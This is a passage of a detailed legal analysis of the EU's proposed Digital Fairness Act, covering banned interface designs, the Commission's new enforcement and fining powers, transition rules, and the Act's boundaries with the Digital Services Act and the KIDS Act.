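Article 10(1) would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas the similar ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. When Henna Virkkunen presented the proposal, she cited a notice falsely claiming that only five items were left as an example of a dark pattern, according to Ströbele Romero. An authority could treat such a notice as an interface design likely to deceive, as well as a misleading action. If a blacklist entry clearly covered false stock notices, the authority would not need to examine their effect on shoppers.

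The general clause requires a lack of professional diligence as well as an effect on consumers, but Article 10(1), as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes it, mentions only the effect. An authority would therefore have less to prove against a trader that repeats a true notice in a pop-up on every page, although judges could still disagree about when repetition becomes manipulation. Domínguez de Olazábal supports the ban but wants the legislators to clarify how it relates to existing consumer law.

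#### Why a breach would be unfair in itself

Article 5(4) of the UCPD classes misleading and aggressive practices as unfair. The DFA would add a point (c), making any breach of a Chapter III obligation unfair too. An authority would only need to show that the trader had broken the specific rule, for example by failing to send the reminder at the end of a free trial. It would not also have to examine professional diligence or the average consumer's decisions.

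Some Chapter III rules would still require evidence about effects because they contain their own tests. Article 13, for example, applies only to personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm. A student discount would rarely meet that condition, but a higher price for a stranded traveller might.

Automatic unfairness also has a drawback, because it covers harmless mistakes. Article 11(1) would require influencers to label commercial messages "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". An influencer who wrote "paid partnership" instead would breach the article as worded, even if every follower understood the label. But influencers and authorities would no longer have to argue about which labels are clear enough. Authorities could reserve penalties for cases where the wording hid the payment.

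Article 5(4)(c) makes a breach unfair but does not make compliance fair. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether a feature covered by Article 17 could still be unlawful under the ban on manipulative interfaces or the general rules, even if users can turn it off. The structure of the law suggests that it could. For example, a company would be misleading users if it let them turn off daily streaks but falsely told them that they would lose their data by doing so. It is less clear whether an honestly presented feature could be unfair merely because it is hard to resist. A sentence stating that the other bans still apply to companies that comply with Article 17 would keep them from using the off switch as a general defence.

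### How the Commission could update the lists

Only Parliament and the Council can change the UCPD's blacklist, through a full legislative procedure. This can take years, while companies can redesign a checkout page in days. The Commission proposed the green transition entries in March 2022, Parliament and the Council adopted them in February 2024, and they applied from September 2026, four and a half years after the proposal.

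Article 10(3) of the DFA would let the Commission add to or modify the list of banned interface designs through delegated acts. Article 17 would also let it add to the list of addictive features. A company would have to stop using a newly banned design, but it could keep a newly listed addictive feature if it let users turn it off.

Under Article 290 TFEU, Parliament and the Council can let the Commission use delegated acts to supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and that law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. They can also reserve the right to revoke the power, or to block an individual delegated act by objecting within a set period, usually two months.

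A dispute is likely over whether new outright bans are essential elements, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. The Court of Justice held in a 2012 case on the surveillance of sea borders that only the legislature can adopt provisions that require political choices. A blacklist entry arguably involves such a choice, because it bans a design even where a trader could show that the design misled nobody.

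The best defence of the Commission's power to blacklist designs is that Parliament and the Council would already have made the political choice in Article 10(1). The Commission would be applying their general ban to a new example if it blacklisted a design that typically deceives or manipulates people. This argument would not justify banning a design merely because it is irritating or unpopular. The power would be easier to defend if Article 10(3) required evidence that a design usually has one of the effects in Article 10(1).

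Sibony and colleagues want the Commission's power to update the blacklist by delegated act to cover the whole list, not only digital practices. They would therefore move the power from Articles 10 and 17 to Article 5. They had called for updates by delegated act in an earlier article, *Back to the Future-Proof*.

The argument for the extension is consistent, since the harm to a consumer does not depend on the medium. But the extension would give the Commission control over a list that applies to every kind of trade. The general clause could guide the Commission, as Article 10(1) would for interfaces, but it is so broad that it would be a weaker constraint. Offline sales methods also tend to change more slowly than software, so the Commission's narrower power covers the area where speed is most needed. That power is probably also easier to defend in court.

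### The Simplification Directive

The European Commission describes the Simplification Directive's changes to the Consumer Rights Directive as "targeted amendments" to reduce traders' administrative burdens while maintaining consumer protection online. The Simplification Directive would also amend the ePrivacy Directive, which includes the EU's rules on cookies and marketing emails.

The clearest example is Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive, which requires member states to stop companies from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces when they sell financial services at a distance, such as a loan through an app. States must address at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking for a choice the customer has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. Because states can choose among the three, a lender may face different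 rules in each country.

These rules have applied only since June 2026. The Commission would replace Article 16e with Article 10 of the DFA. Consumers should lose little, because the ban on manipulative interfaces would remain and member states could still set stricter rules for financial services under the exception the DFA keeps.

If Article 16e disappeared before the DFA applied, however, borrowers would temporarily have to rely on the UCPD's general tests. If Parliament and the Council weakened Article 10 but still removed Article 16e, the loss of protection would be permanent. They therefore need to negotiate the two texts together. The 27 national parliaments would also have to go through another round of transposition before the Simplification Directive saved traders any work.

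The DFA also contains simplification measures. Under the UCPD, a trader who invites consumers to buy a product must give a geographical address. Article 7(4) of the DFA would drop this requirement for traders who do not sell directly to consumers, including influencers. An influencer who works from home could then promote a company's shoes without publishing a home address, and customers could still take complaints to the seller.

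In *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, Duball (2026) quotes McGrath saying that simplification "does not mean deregulation". The removal of Article 16e and the change for influencers are consistent with that, provided that negotiators keep the DFA's replacement rule.

### The changeover

Under Article 40, the DFA would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which for EU regulations is normally 20 days after publication in the Official Journal. The expert collection by Busch and colleagues cites a timetable that would make the DFA fully binding by 2030 at the latest. If it entered into force on 1 March 2029, for example, traders would have to comply from 1 March 2030. The UCPD's repeal would need to take effect on the same day to avoid either a gap with no general law on unfair practices or a period when both laws apply.

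According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 12 months is short for a law that would require companies to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet. The General Data Protection Regulation gave companies two years, and most of the Digital Services Act applied after 15 months. Twelve months is ample for the inherited rules, since traders should already be complying with them. Complying with the new duties in Chapter III would take longer, particularly for a small shop that buys its checkout software from a supplier and cannot change it alone. The legislators could apply the inherited rules after 12 months and give traders longer for the new duties, although consumers would then wait longer for the new protections.

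#### References and national laws

Many EU laws refer to the UCPD. To avoid amending each of them, the Commission proposes that every reference to the old directive count as a reference to the DFA. This would preserve rights under those laws. For example, the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions allows consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many people for breaches of the laws it lists, including the UCPD. After the changeover, these organisations should be able to bring such actions under the DFA, including for breaches of Chapter III.

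When withdrawing the provisions that transposed the UCPD, member states could keep the rules that the DFA does not replace. Finland's parliament, for instance, would have to go through the Consumer Protection Act provision by provision to work out which ones to withdraw.

#### Conduct before the changeover

A repeal does not normally excuse earlier infringements. If a shop showed a false stock notice a month before the DFA applied, an authority could still penalise it under the national law in force at the time. The authority could not use Chapter III to fine a company for failing to send a trial reminder when no law yet required one, because EU law prohibits retroactive penalties.

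Orders to stop a practice work differently because they concern future conduct. German courts generally grant such an order only if the conduct was unlawful both when it took place and when the court decides. A false stock notice would meet both conditions, because the UCPD and the DFA both prohibit it. Cases that straddle the date would be harder, such as a free trial that begins two weeks before the DFA applies and ends two weeks after. The Court of Justice generally applies new rules at once to the future effects of existing situations, so the customer would probably be entitled to the reminder. A transitional provision could settle the question before it affects millions of subscriptions.

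## How the Commission would gain power to investigate and fine

A directly applicable law would give the Commission rules it could enforce itself, but the enforcement procedure is in the new CPC Regulation, another part of the package. At present the Commission helps national authorities coordinate their cases but cannot enforce consumer law against a trader, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua noted in *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

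### Cross-border enforcement today

The current CPC Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/2394, has applied since January 2020. It requires member states to give their consumer authorities certain minimum powers, including the power to demand documents, inspect premises, make test purchases and impose fines. As a last resort, the authorities can have a website blocked. Each authority can use these powers only on its own territory, so a Finnish official who needs evidence from a company's office in Dublin has to ask the Irish authority for it.

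The regulation has a separate procedure for larger cases. An infringement is "widespread" if it harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of consumers in at least two member states other than the one where the conduct took place, the trader is based, or its evidence or assets are located. It is also widespread if one trader engages in the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time.

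A "widespread infringement with a Union dimension" must affect, or be likely to affect, consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, which together must have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. That currently means 18 states and about 300 million people. A scheme aimed only at Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland would not qualify, because it would reach too few states and slightly too few people. A scheme confined to the 18 smallest states would also fall short, since they have only about a fifth of the population.

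The thresholds depend on where consumers live, not on how much the trader sells. A small web shop that delivers to all 27 EU countries could meet them with one false notice about stock levels on its home page.

A case with a Union dimension now runs as follows:

1. An authority, the Commission or an approved outside body, such as a consumer organisation, raises an alert.
2. The national authorities concerned launch a coordinated action and investigate in their own countries, while the Commission coordinates.
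3. The authorities agree a common position on the trader's conduct and normally send it to the trader, who can offer commitments to change.
4. If the trader offers nothing adequate, the authorities take measures under their own national laws, which can include fines.

In February 2021 BEUC complained about TikTok's hidden advertising and its sale of virtual coins, among other things. National consumer authorities and the Commission opened a dialogue with the company that May and closed it in June 2022, after TikTok promised to label paid advertisements and make the price of coins clearer. TikTok paid no fine, and BEUC objected that the company could still profile children for advertising.

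The second action concerned airlines that invited passengers to pay extra to offset a flight's emissions. BEUC complained in June 2023, and the Commission and national authorities wrote to 20 airlines in April 2024. In November 2025, 21 airlines promised to change their claims. The action also ended without a fine, more than two years after the complaint.

Both actions changed companies' conduct across the EU, which separate national cases might not have done. But if a company negotiates for two years and then promises to stop, it keeps whatever it earned from the practice in the meantime. If the talks fail, the authorities have to start enforcement country by country.

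The *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026) from Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations, attributes the uneven application of the rules partly to wide gaps between active and passive national authorities. Euroconsumers also objects that authorities have no duty to update consumer organisations that have sent them evidence and alerts. An organisation deciding whether to sue a company it has reported may therefore not know whether the authorities are about to act.

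ECC-Net's *Strengthening cross-border enforcement by revising Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC)* (2026) draws on an internal survey in which the network's main concerns were the system's speed and "perceived outcomes". Both organisations want reform and neither is neutral, but the TikTok and airline cases support the complaint about speed.

### Which cases the Commission could take

The Commission moved towards direct powers in stages. In its consumer strategy of November 2025, it promised only to assess whether to centralise enforcement "in specific cases", according to SCL's *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda*. By the following April, it was considering direct powers for the biggest cross-border cases, according to Brandstätter's MLex report *EU mulls change in key consumer protection law to strengthen enforcement* (2026).

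Under the proposals, the Commission could investigate and act against widespread infringements with a Union dimension. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 30(4) of the DFA grants this power and refers to Chapter III of the new CPC Regulation for how the Commission would use it. The DFA has a separate Chapter III, which covers digital fairness.

The limits on fines also appear in Article 35 of the DFA. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) lists the 6% fine among the changes to the CPC Regulation, which would contain the Commission's new powers of investigation. For unfair commercial practices, however, the blog places the 6% limit in Article 35(6) of the DFA. Parliament and the Council would therefore have to keep the two texts consistent. If they deleted the procedure from the CPC Regulation but left Article 35 unchanged, the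 DFA would still provide for the fine, but the Commission could not impose it.

The Commission could use the power to enforce the whole DFA, including the bans inherited from the UCPD. It could act against a false "only five left" notice shown throughout the EU, or against autoplay that has no off switch. The power would probably also cover the travel and geo-blocking regulations that the CPC proposal would amend, but not the Consumer Rights Directive.

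If the new CPC Regulation kept the present thresholds, they would exclude some serious cases, such as a subscription trap that cost people in ten countries €200 million. A trivial breach on a website open to all of Europe would meet the thresholds, but EUbusiness describes the targets as large-scale cases with a "major impact on consumers", which suggests that the Commission would not pursue it.

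### From opening a case to the courts

The Commission already investigates and fines companies under competition law and the Digital Services Act. A consumer case would probably go through similar stages.

#### Opening and investigation

The Commission could learn of an infringement from national authorities, consumer organisations or its own monitoring. Company employees might also report infringements, since the CPC proposal would amend the EU's whistleblower directive. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on the largest platforms, amended the same directive to protect people who report breaches of that Act.

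After opening a case, the Commission would need evidence from inside the company. For the stock notice, it would want warehouse records and the results of any tests that showed customers different versions of the page. The case would be much stronger if records showed that the shop knew the number was false and kept the notice because it raised sales. Under the present system, an authority in one country may hold the warehouse records while an authority in another has access to the designers.

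Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can demand information, interview people and inspect premises. The headline of *Mit dem Digital Fairness Act macht sich Brüssel zur europäischen Verbraucherpolizei* (2026), a press release from Austria's right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ), mentions business premises as well as fines. This suggests the Commission would gain a similar power to inspect premises in consumer cases.

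#### Commitments

A company under investigation can often end the case by offering changes that the Commission then makes binding, as under the Digital Services Act. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days. It also promised not to bring them back, and the Commission made that promise binding in August.

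That case took 105 days, while the consumer authorities' earlier dialogue with TikTok took 13 months. It was also much simpler, because it concerned one new feature in two countries. Still, TikTok conceded quickly when the Commission could impose a suspension itself, and consumer authorities could expect central enforcement powers to have a similar effect.

#### Decision and fine

If the company offered nothing acceptable, the Commission could decide that it had broken the law, order it to stop and fine it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would require the Commission to hear the company first, let it see its file and give reasons for the decision.

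Contested cases would probably remain slow. The Commission opened its first full case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later. This took longer than the authorities' dialogue with TikTok and only slightly less time than the whole airline case. Central powers may therefore do more to encourage early settlements than to shorten contested cases.

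#### Court review

The company could challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months of notification, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A challenge would not automatically suspend the fine. The General Court can annul any unlawful decision, but it can set a different fine only where the relevant law gives it "unlimited jurisdiction", as competition law and the Digital Services Act do.

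Litigation can last much longer than the investigation. The Commission imposed a €1.06 billion competition fine on Intel in 2009, and the Court of Justice did not confirm the fine's annulment until 2024. Most cases are shorter, but a company facing a large fine has good reason to use every appeal.

### How large the fines could be

Article 35(6) would let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Article 35(3) and (4) would keep the present rule for fines that national authorities impose in coordinated cases. Under that rule, national law must set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if no turnover figures are available.

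Suppose a company has a turnover of €10 billion worldwide, of which €1 billion comes from the states concerned:

- Commission: 6% × €10 billion = €600 million
- National authorities: 4% × €1 billion = €40 million

The Commission's fines could never exceed €600 million, whereas member states would have to set their own maximum at €40 million or more.

Most of the fifteenfold difference comes from which turnover is counted rather than the higher percentage. For a European retailer with all of its €1 billion turnover in the states concerned, the two maximum fines would be €60 million and €40 million.

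| Company | Worldwide turnover | Turnover in the states concerned | Commission's ceiling | Lowest permitted national ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global seller | €10 billion | €1 billion | €600 million | €40 million |
| European retailer | €1 billion | €1 billion | €60 million | €40 million |
| Global seller with unknown sales in those states | €10 billion | Unknown | €600 million | €2 million |

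The last row shows a weakness in the national rule. A company with sales above €50 million in the states concerned could benefit if authorities had no turnover figures, because 4 per cent of €50 million is €2 million. National authorities can demand the figures, but they have little power over a seller with no office in the EU. The Commission would need only the worldwide turnover, which listed companies publish.

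The maximum fine for a company that belongs to a group would depend on whether only its own turnover counts or the whole group's. If the global seller in the example dealt with Europeans through an Irish subsidiary with a turnover of €1 billion, and only the subsidiary's turnover counted, the Commission's ceiling would fall from €600 million to €60 million. EU competition law usually avoids this problem by treating a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking.

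#### Whether the higher ceiling would deter

A fine deters a company that acts for profit if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

chance of a fine × amount of the fine > profit from the practice

Suppose false stock notices earn the global seller €50 million. A fine of €40 million would leave it €10 million better off even if authorities were certain to catch it. If it expected a one-in-five chance of a fine, the fine would have to exceed €250 million to make the notices unprofitable on average. The Commission's ceiling allows a fine that large, but the lowest ceiling a member state may set does not.

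Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. Under the UCPD, authorities must consider factors such as how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, what the trader gained, its past conduct and its efforts to repair the damage. In the formula, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling the amount, so the number of cases matters as much as the size of the fines. National authorities would still bring most of the cases.

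### What national authorities would keep

National authorities would continue to handle infringements confined to one country, cross-border cases below the thresholds, and breaches of national laws that implement directives. They would also have to handle large cases that the Commission did not take. The proposal would set them deadlines for key steps in joint cases and improve how they coordinate penalties, including when authorities in different countries collect fines, as EUbusiness reports.

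Coordination matters because the Charter forbids punishing the same company twice for the same offence. The Italian competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 for unfair commercial practices over diesel cars with manipulated emissions. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, and Volkswagen accepted that fine while still contesting the Italian one. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Italy could not uphold its fine if both fines concerned the same facts, unless the two proceedings met strict conditions, including sufficient coordination.

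The same problem could arise between the Commission and a national authority. If a small national fine became final first, the company might argue that the Commission could no longer impose a much larger one for the same conduct. Competition law reduces this risk by taking a case away from national authorities once the Commission opens proceedings. A marketplace could also face a parallel case under the Digital Services Act.

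Elisabeth Dieringer, a Freedom Party MEP on Parliament's consumer protection committee, accuses the Commission of making itself a "European consumer police", and the party warns in its headline that national authorities would lose powers. Under a rule like the one in competition law, this objection would be partly right, because those authorities would lose some control over the largest cases. But few of them could investigate a global company across 27 countries alone, and they would keep the smaller cases, which are far more numerous.

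### Sellers outside the EU

The European Commission points out that the UCPD already applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is established. However, enforcing it against a seller with no office, staff or assets in the EU is much harder. The CPC proposal would therefore require companies from outside the EU to have a legal representative in the EU to deal with the authorities on their behalf, as Xinhua reports.

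A representative would give authorities someone to send questions and orders to. Unless the representative were also liable, it would be less help in collecting a fine from a seller that kept its money abroad. The Digital Services Act allows authorities to hold an intermediary's representative liable for breaches of the Act. Similar liability for shops' representatives would give authorities more leverage but also make representatives more expensive for honest small sellers abroad.

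The companies most likely to break the rules are also the least likely to appoint a representative. EuroCommerce's *Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026) proposed an EU instrument to temporarily limit or suspend a seller's access to the Union market. Losing European customers would put pressure on a seller that ignores letters and fines, but the measure would also hurt people waiting for refunds or deliveries. It would therefore suit repeated, serious infringements better than a dispute over a button's label.

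European retailers would benefit from tougher action against foreign competitors, but their point about equal treatment is fair. A clothing shop in Ghent that corrects its stock notices loses sales if a seller abroad keeps displaying false ones. In a joint statement the day after the proposal, Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe accepted a stronger role for the Commission in EU-wide cases, provided its powers were "clearly defined and proportionate". They otherwise criticised the DFA as a burden on businesses that already comply.

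Euroconsumers also strongly supports giving the Commission direct powers. It agrees with the retailers on this point, although consumer and business groups disagree about much else in the DFA.

### Staffing and the choice of cases

The Commission would need staff to use these powers effectively. Each large case would require lawyers, investigators who understand interface design, and analysts who can examine a company's data. The Commission funds its supervision under the Digital Services Act through an annual fee on the largest platforms and search engines. Consumer law covers every trader, so there is no similar fixed group of companies to charge, and the money would probably have to come from the EU budget.

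Even with generous funding, the Commission would have to leave most infringements to others. A team that completed five cases a year would need almost 30 years to deal with just the 148 shops where the 2023 sweep found dark patterns. A member state would therefore weaken enforcement if it cut its own authority's budget because the Commission was taking over.

Choosing a few cases from many also exposes the Commission to suspicion of political motives. It is a political body that negotiates trade agreements with the countries where many of the largest companies are based. After it fined X, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on American technology platforms. A large fine on an American or Chinese marketplace under the DFA could provoke a similar dispute, and a decision not to fine one could look like a concession.

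National authorities can be pressured too, and may hesitate to punish a company that employs thousands of people in their country. The Commission is less exposed to that particular pressure, which is a good reason to give it some cases. Its choice of cases would be easier to trust if it had to publish its criteria, such as the number of people affected and the trader's record, and explain why it refused any case that several authorities had referred to it.

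Those refusals would also need a deadline. If national authorities took no action for a year while the Commission considered a case, consumers could wait longer than they do now.

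## How the proposal divides the ground with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the Commission already supervises the largest online platforms, bans manipulative design. The DFA would add a similar ban, which would fill a gap in some cases and repeat an existing rule in others, depending on the company, the design and the user's age.

### The gap in Article 25

The DSA regulates intermediaries, which carry or store information that other people provide. Its ban on manipulative design, Article 25(1), applies only to online platforms, which are intermediaries that also spread this information to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. A shop that sells its own coats on its own website is not an online platform, even if the site includes customer reviews, because the reviews are only a minor addition to the shop.

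Article 25(1) of the DSA bars platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DSA exempts most platforms that have fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets.

Article 25(2) narrows the ban much further, because it excludes practices covered by the UCPD or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Data protection law therefore governs a misleading cookie banner, while the UCPD governs a false "only five left" notice, regardless of the platform's size.

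The words "covered by" can be read in two ways. The wide reading excludes from Article 25 every practice within the UCPD's scope, which includes almost everything a trader does to sell to consumers. The narrow reading excludes only practices that the UCPD prohibits, so Article 25 can still apply to a design that the UCPD allows. The Bamberg court that ruled against a ticket seller in 2025 applied the DSA to insurance prompts in a checkout, which fits the narrow reading better.

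Article 10(1) of the DFA would use much of the wording of the ban in Article 25 of the DSA but apply it to every trader with an online interface. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it "closes the gap that the DSA deliberately left open". A design would breach Article 10 if it were merely likely to deceive or manipulate, but the article would protect only consumers, and its test for other kinds of distortion concerns their economic behaviour. Article 25 protects everyone who uses a platform, including businesses, and concerns their ability to make free and informed decisions of any kind.

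### What would be left of Article 25

Article 25(2) of the DSA excludes practices covered by the UCPD from the DSA's ban on manipulative interface design. The European Commission proposes that references to the UCPD in other laws count as references to the DFA, which would change what Article 25(2) excludes without amending the DSA. Because the DFA would treat continued use of a service as a transactional decision, the exclusion could grow to include designs that keep people scrolling without selling them anything.

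Article 25 would still apply to designs that have little to do with consumers' economic decisions. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *digital fairness act a necessary safeguard or unnecessary duplication* gives the example of tools for reporting illegal content. The Commission and Ireland's media regulator were assessing whether some providers had designed these tools to confuse users and discourage reports. Someone who reports a violent video is not deciding whether to buy anything. Article 25 would also still protect business users, because they are not consumers. For example, it would apply if a marketplace hid the cheaper of two fee plans from the small businesses that sell through it.

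It would be harder to tell which law applies to other designs. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for its blue checkmark, which had once marked accounts whose owners the company had verified. X began selling the checkmark to anyone, and the Commission found under Article 25 that this deceived users about which accounts were authentic. Under the DFA, a company in X's position could argue that the checkmark is part of a paid subscription and affects whether people continue to use the service. If a court agreed, and interpreted "covered by" broadly, the Commission would have brought the case under the wrong law.

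According to the introduction to the expert statements by Busch and colleagues, the DFA itself would give way to existing laws such as the DSA, and to the planned EU KIDS Act, where they overlap. Article 25 of the DSA and the DFA would then each give way to the other, so a company could tell each authority that the other law applied.

The two rules can sensibly be read together if an authority first asks whether the DFA covers the practice. If it does, Article 25 of the DSA does not apply, so the two laws do not overlap there. The DFA's rule giving priority to the DSA would then matter only for the parts of the DSA that have no such exclusion, such as those on advertising and systemic risks. Parliament and the Council could avoid years of litigation by stating in Article 25(2) that this question comes first.

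### Influencers and targeted advertising

The proposal deals more neatly with influencers. Article 26(2) of the DSA already requires platforms to give users a tool to declare a post commercial, and to label it clearly for viewers. Article 11(2) of the DFA would require influencers to use this tool on platforms covered by the DSA. Under Article 11(6), companies that pay influencers would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers comply. This division is reasonable because influencers cannot build the tool themselves, but they know who has paid for a post, which platforms often cannot.

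The wording of the label could still cause trouble, because the DSA does not specify what a platform's tool must display. Instagram's tool produces the label "Paid partnership", which is not one of the two terms that Article 11(1) would allow. An influencer who used the tool as required would have to add a second label by hand to be safe. Requiring platforms to offer the approved terms would be simpler.

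The DSA also restricts advertising on online platforms. Article 26(3) bans advertisements based on profiling with especially sensitive data, and Article 28(2) bans profiling-based advertisements to users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 of the DFA would in substance extend both bans beyond online platforms, for example to news sites, shops and streaming services. Platforms already bound by the DSA's rules would be exempt from Article 12.

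This exemption leaves two groups to consider, one of which is small platforms. The DSA spares them these duties, so a hobby forum with ten employees is not already bound and would apparently fall under Article 12. The forum would then have the same duty as a shop with ten employees, but this would partly undo the relief that the EU gave small platforms in 2022.

The other group is advertisers. Suppose a shoe company asks a social network to show its advertisements to 15-year-olds whose profiles suggest an interest in skateboarding. The DSA binds the network, which would be exempt from Article 12. The shoe company is also a trader, but the exemption, as the blog describes it, would not protect it. If legislators want both companies to be responsible, they should say so clearly, because an advertiser may assume that the network has checked everything.

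### One false notice on three websites

The false "only five left" notice shows how the boundary would work in practice. Suppose three companies each generate the notice themselves and know that it is untrue:

- A shop in Ghent with eight employees sells its own coats on its own website to customers in Belgium.
- A Dutch marketplace with 120 employees lets other traders sell to consumers in the Netherlands, Germany and Austria.
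- A global marketplace has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission has designated it as a very large online platform.

| | Small shop | Mid-sized marketplace | Very large marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on the notice today | UCPD, through national law | UCPD, through national law | UCPD, through national law |
| Law on the notice under the proposal | DFA | DFA | DFA, and possibly the DSA's rules on systemic risks |
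| Main enforcer under the proposal | Belgian consumer authority | National consumer authorities, jointly if necessary | Commission |
| Highest possible fine under the proposal | Set by Belgian law | Set by national law, but at least 4% of turnover in the states concerned in a joint case | 6% of worldwide turnover under either law |

The DSA would not apply to the shop. The Dutch marketplace is an online platform and too big for the small-firm exemption, so Article 25 of the DSA binds it in principle, but Article 25(2) excludes the false notice, at least on the wide reading. The result would differ if the marketplace had designed a confusing form for reporting counterfeit coats. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators enforce the DSA against platforms of this size (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). They can fine a platform up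 to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In a country that set the lowest maximum fine EU law allows for consumer cases, the confusing form could therefore cost the marketplace more than the false notice.

In the Netherlands, the Authority for Consumers and Markets handles both kinds of case, so the same officials could decide which law to use. An Irish marketplace would deal with the media regulator about the form and the consumer authority about the notice.

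Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA also require the very large marketplace to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including risks to consumer protection. A single false notice would hardly be a systemic risk, but software that produced false notices for millions of products might be, and the Commission could then examine the same design under both laws.

### The risk of two proceedings for one act

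Companies already face parallel proceedings under the DSA and consumer law. On 31 October 2024 the Commission opened a DSA case against the Chinese marketplace Temu, partly over potentially addictive design. Eight days later, the Commission and national consumer authorities announced that Temu also appeared to be breaking consumer law with fake discounts and pressure selling. Under the new rules, the Commission could bring both kinds of case itself.

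The Charter's ban on double punishment, at issue in the Volkswagen case, also rules out a second trial for the same offence. It applies when the penalties are severe enough to count as criminal. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice set out how the rule works when laws overlap. Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over a discount system it considered discriminatory. The competition authority then fined bpost about €37 million for the same system, which it regarded as an abuse of a dominant position. Meanwhile, bpost challenged the regulator's fine, and a Brussels court annulled it after finding no discrimination.

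The Court held that the facts decide whether two cases concern the same offence, whatever legal label each authority uses. It still allowed a second case on the same facts if several conditions were met:

- The law provides for both proceedings, and they pursue different legitimate objectives.
- Clear and precise rules let the company predict that it could face both.
- The authorities coordinate their work and act close together in time.
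- The penalties together are no heavier than the seriousness of the conduct requires.

For the very large marketplace, the answer would depend on how the Commission framed its cases. The DSA requires the company to assess the risks of its notice software, and failing to do so is a different fact from showing consumers false notices. A charge that the company failed to reduce the risk would be much closer to the DFA case, because it would have had to stop showing the notices to do so.

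The Commission could argue that the two laws have different objectives, since the DSA's systemic-risk rules protect society from the effects of very large services while the DFA protects consumers dealing with traders. That argument would be much harder to make if the Commission used Article 25 of the DSA and Article 10 of the DFA against the same design, because both ban manipulation in similar words. The exclusion in Article 25(2) is therefore useful not only to companies but also to the Commission, because it reduces the risk that a court will annul a second fine.

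Coordination should be easier when the Commission runs both cases, although different departments handle platforms and consumer law. If the Commission fined a company twice for one practice, it would have to take the first fine into account when it set the second, so two ceilings of 6% would not entitle it to fine the company 12%.

The *bpost* case also shows that a final ruling clearing a company counts in the same way as a final penalty. If a national authority brought a weak case and lost, the company could cite that ruling against a stronger case on the same facts. The rule against double jeopardy would not prevent a consumer organisation from seeking a court order to stop the practice, because such an order is not a punishment.

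### Children under the KIDS Act, adults under the DFA

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, eight weeks before the DFA. "KIDS" stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces", according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Both are proposed regulations. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that together they would bring the term "addictive design" into the binding provisions of an EU law for the first time.

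According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, most press coverage focused on the minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account without a parent. Children under 13 generally could not have their own account. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a limited "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises. The proposal also specifies when a service must verify a user's age and when it may use a less certain method, such as estimating it.

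Its rules on design matter more for the boundary with the DFA. Article 28 of the DSA already requires platforms to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors, but Dreyer considers it so vague that its practical meaning became clearer only with the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025. Article 9 of the KIDS Act would turn part of those guidelines into law. It would ban building or running social media and video-sharing platforms in ways likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire reports that its examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw minors back, and rewards that users lose if they stay away.

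For adults, Article 17 of the DFA would require only an off switch for features such as autoplay. The KIDS Act's design rules would apply unless the service had established that the user was over 18, so a 40-year-old woman who declined an age check on a video app would get the protections designed for children. If she proved her age, the service could turn autoplay back on, as long as she could switch it off.

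Adults who want a calmer feed would have a reason not to prove their age, because they would lose the protected settings, and platforms would have a reason to keep asking. A platform that nagged users to complete an age check could face a complaint about manipulative design. Legislators could solve this by letting verified adults keep the protected settings, which would be close to the opt-in that the Commission rejected for adults.

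The KIDS Act would also not apply to every service that children use. Its design rules would apply only to social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores and certain AI chatbots. A 14-year-old who opens a shopping app every day to keep up a streak would have to rely on the DFA's off switch, and on Article 28 of the DSA if the app is a marketplace.

Existing authorities would enforce most of the new rules. The authorities that supervise platforms under the DSA would also check whether social media, video and gaming platforms comply with the KIDS Act. Member states would have to designate authorities for video games that are not platforms. So a game with an online community could have a different supervisor from a game that people play alone, even if both use the same daily rewards.

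### What the TikTok case shows about the DSA

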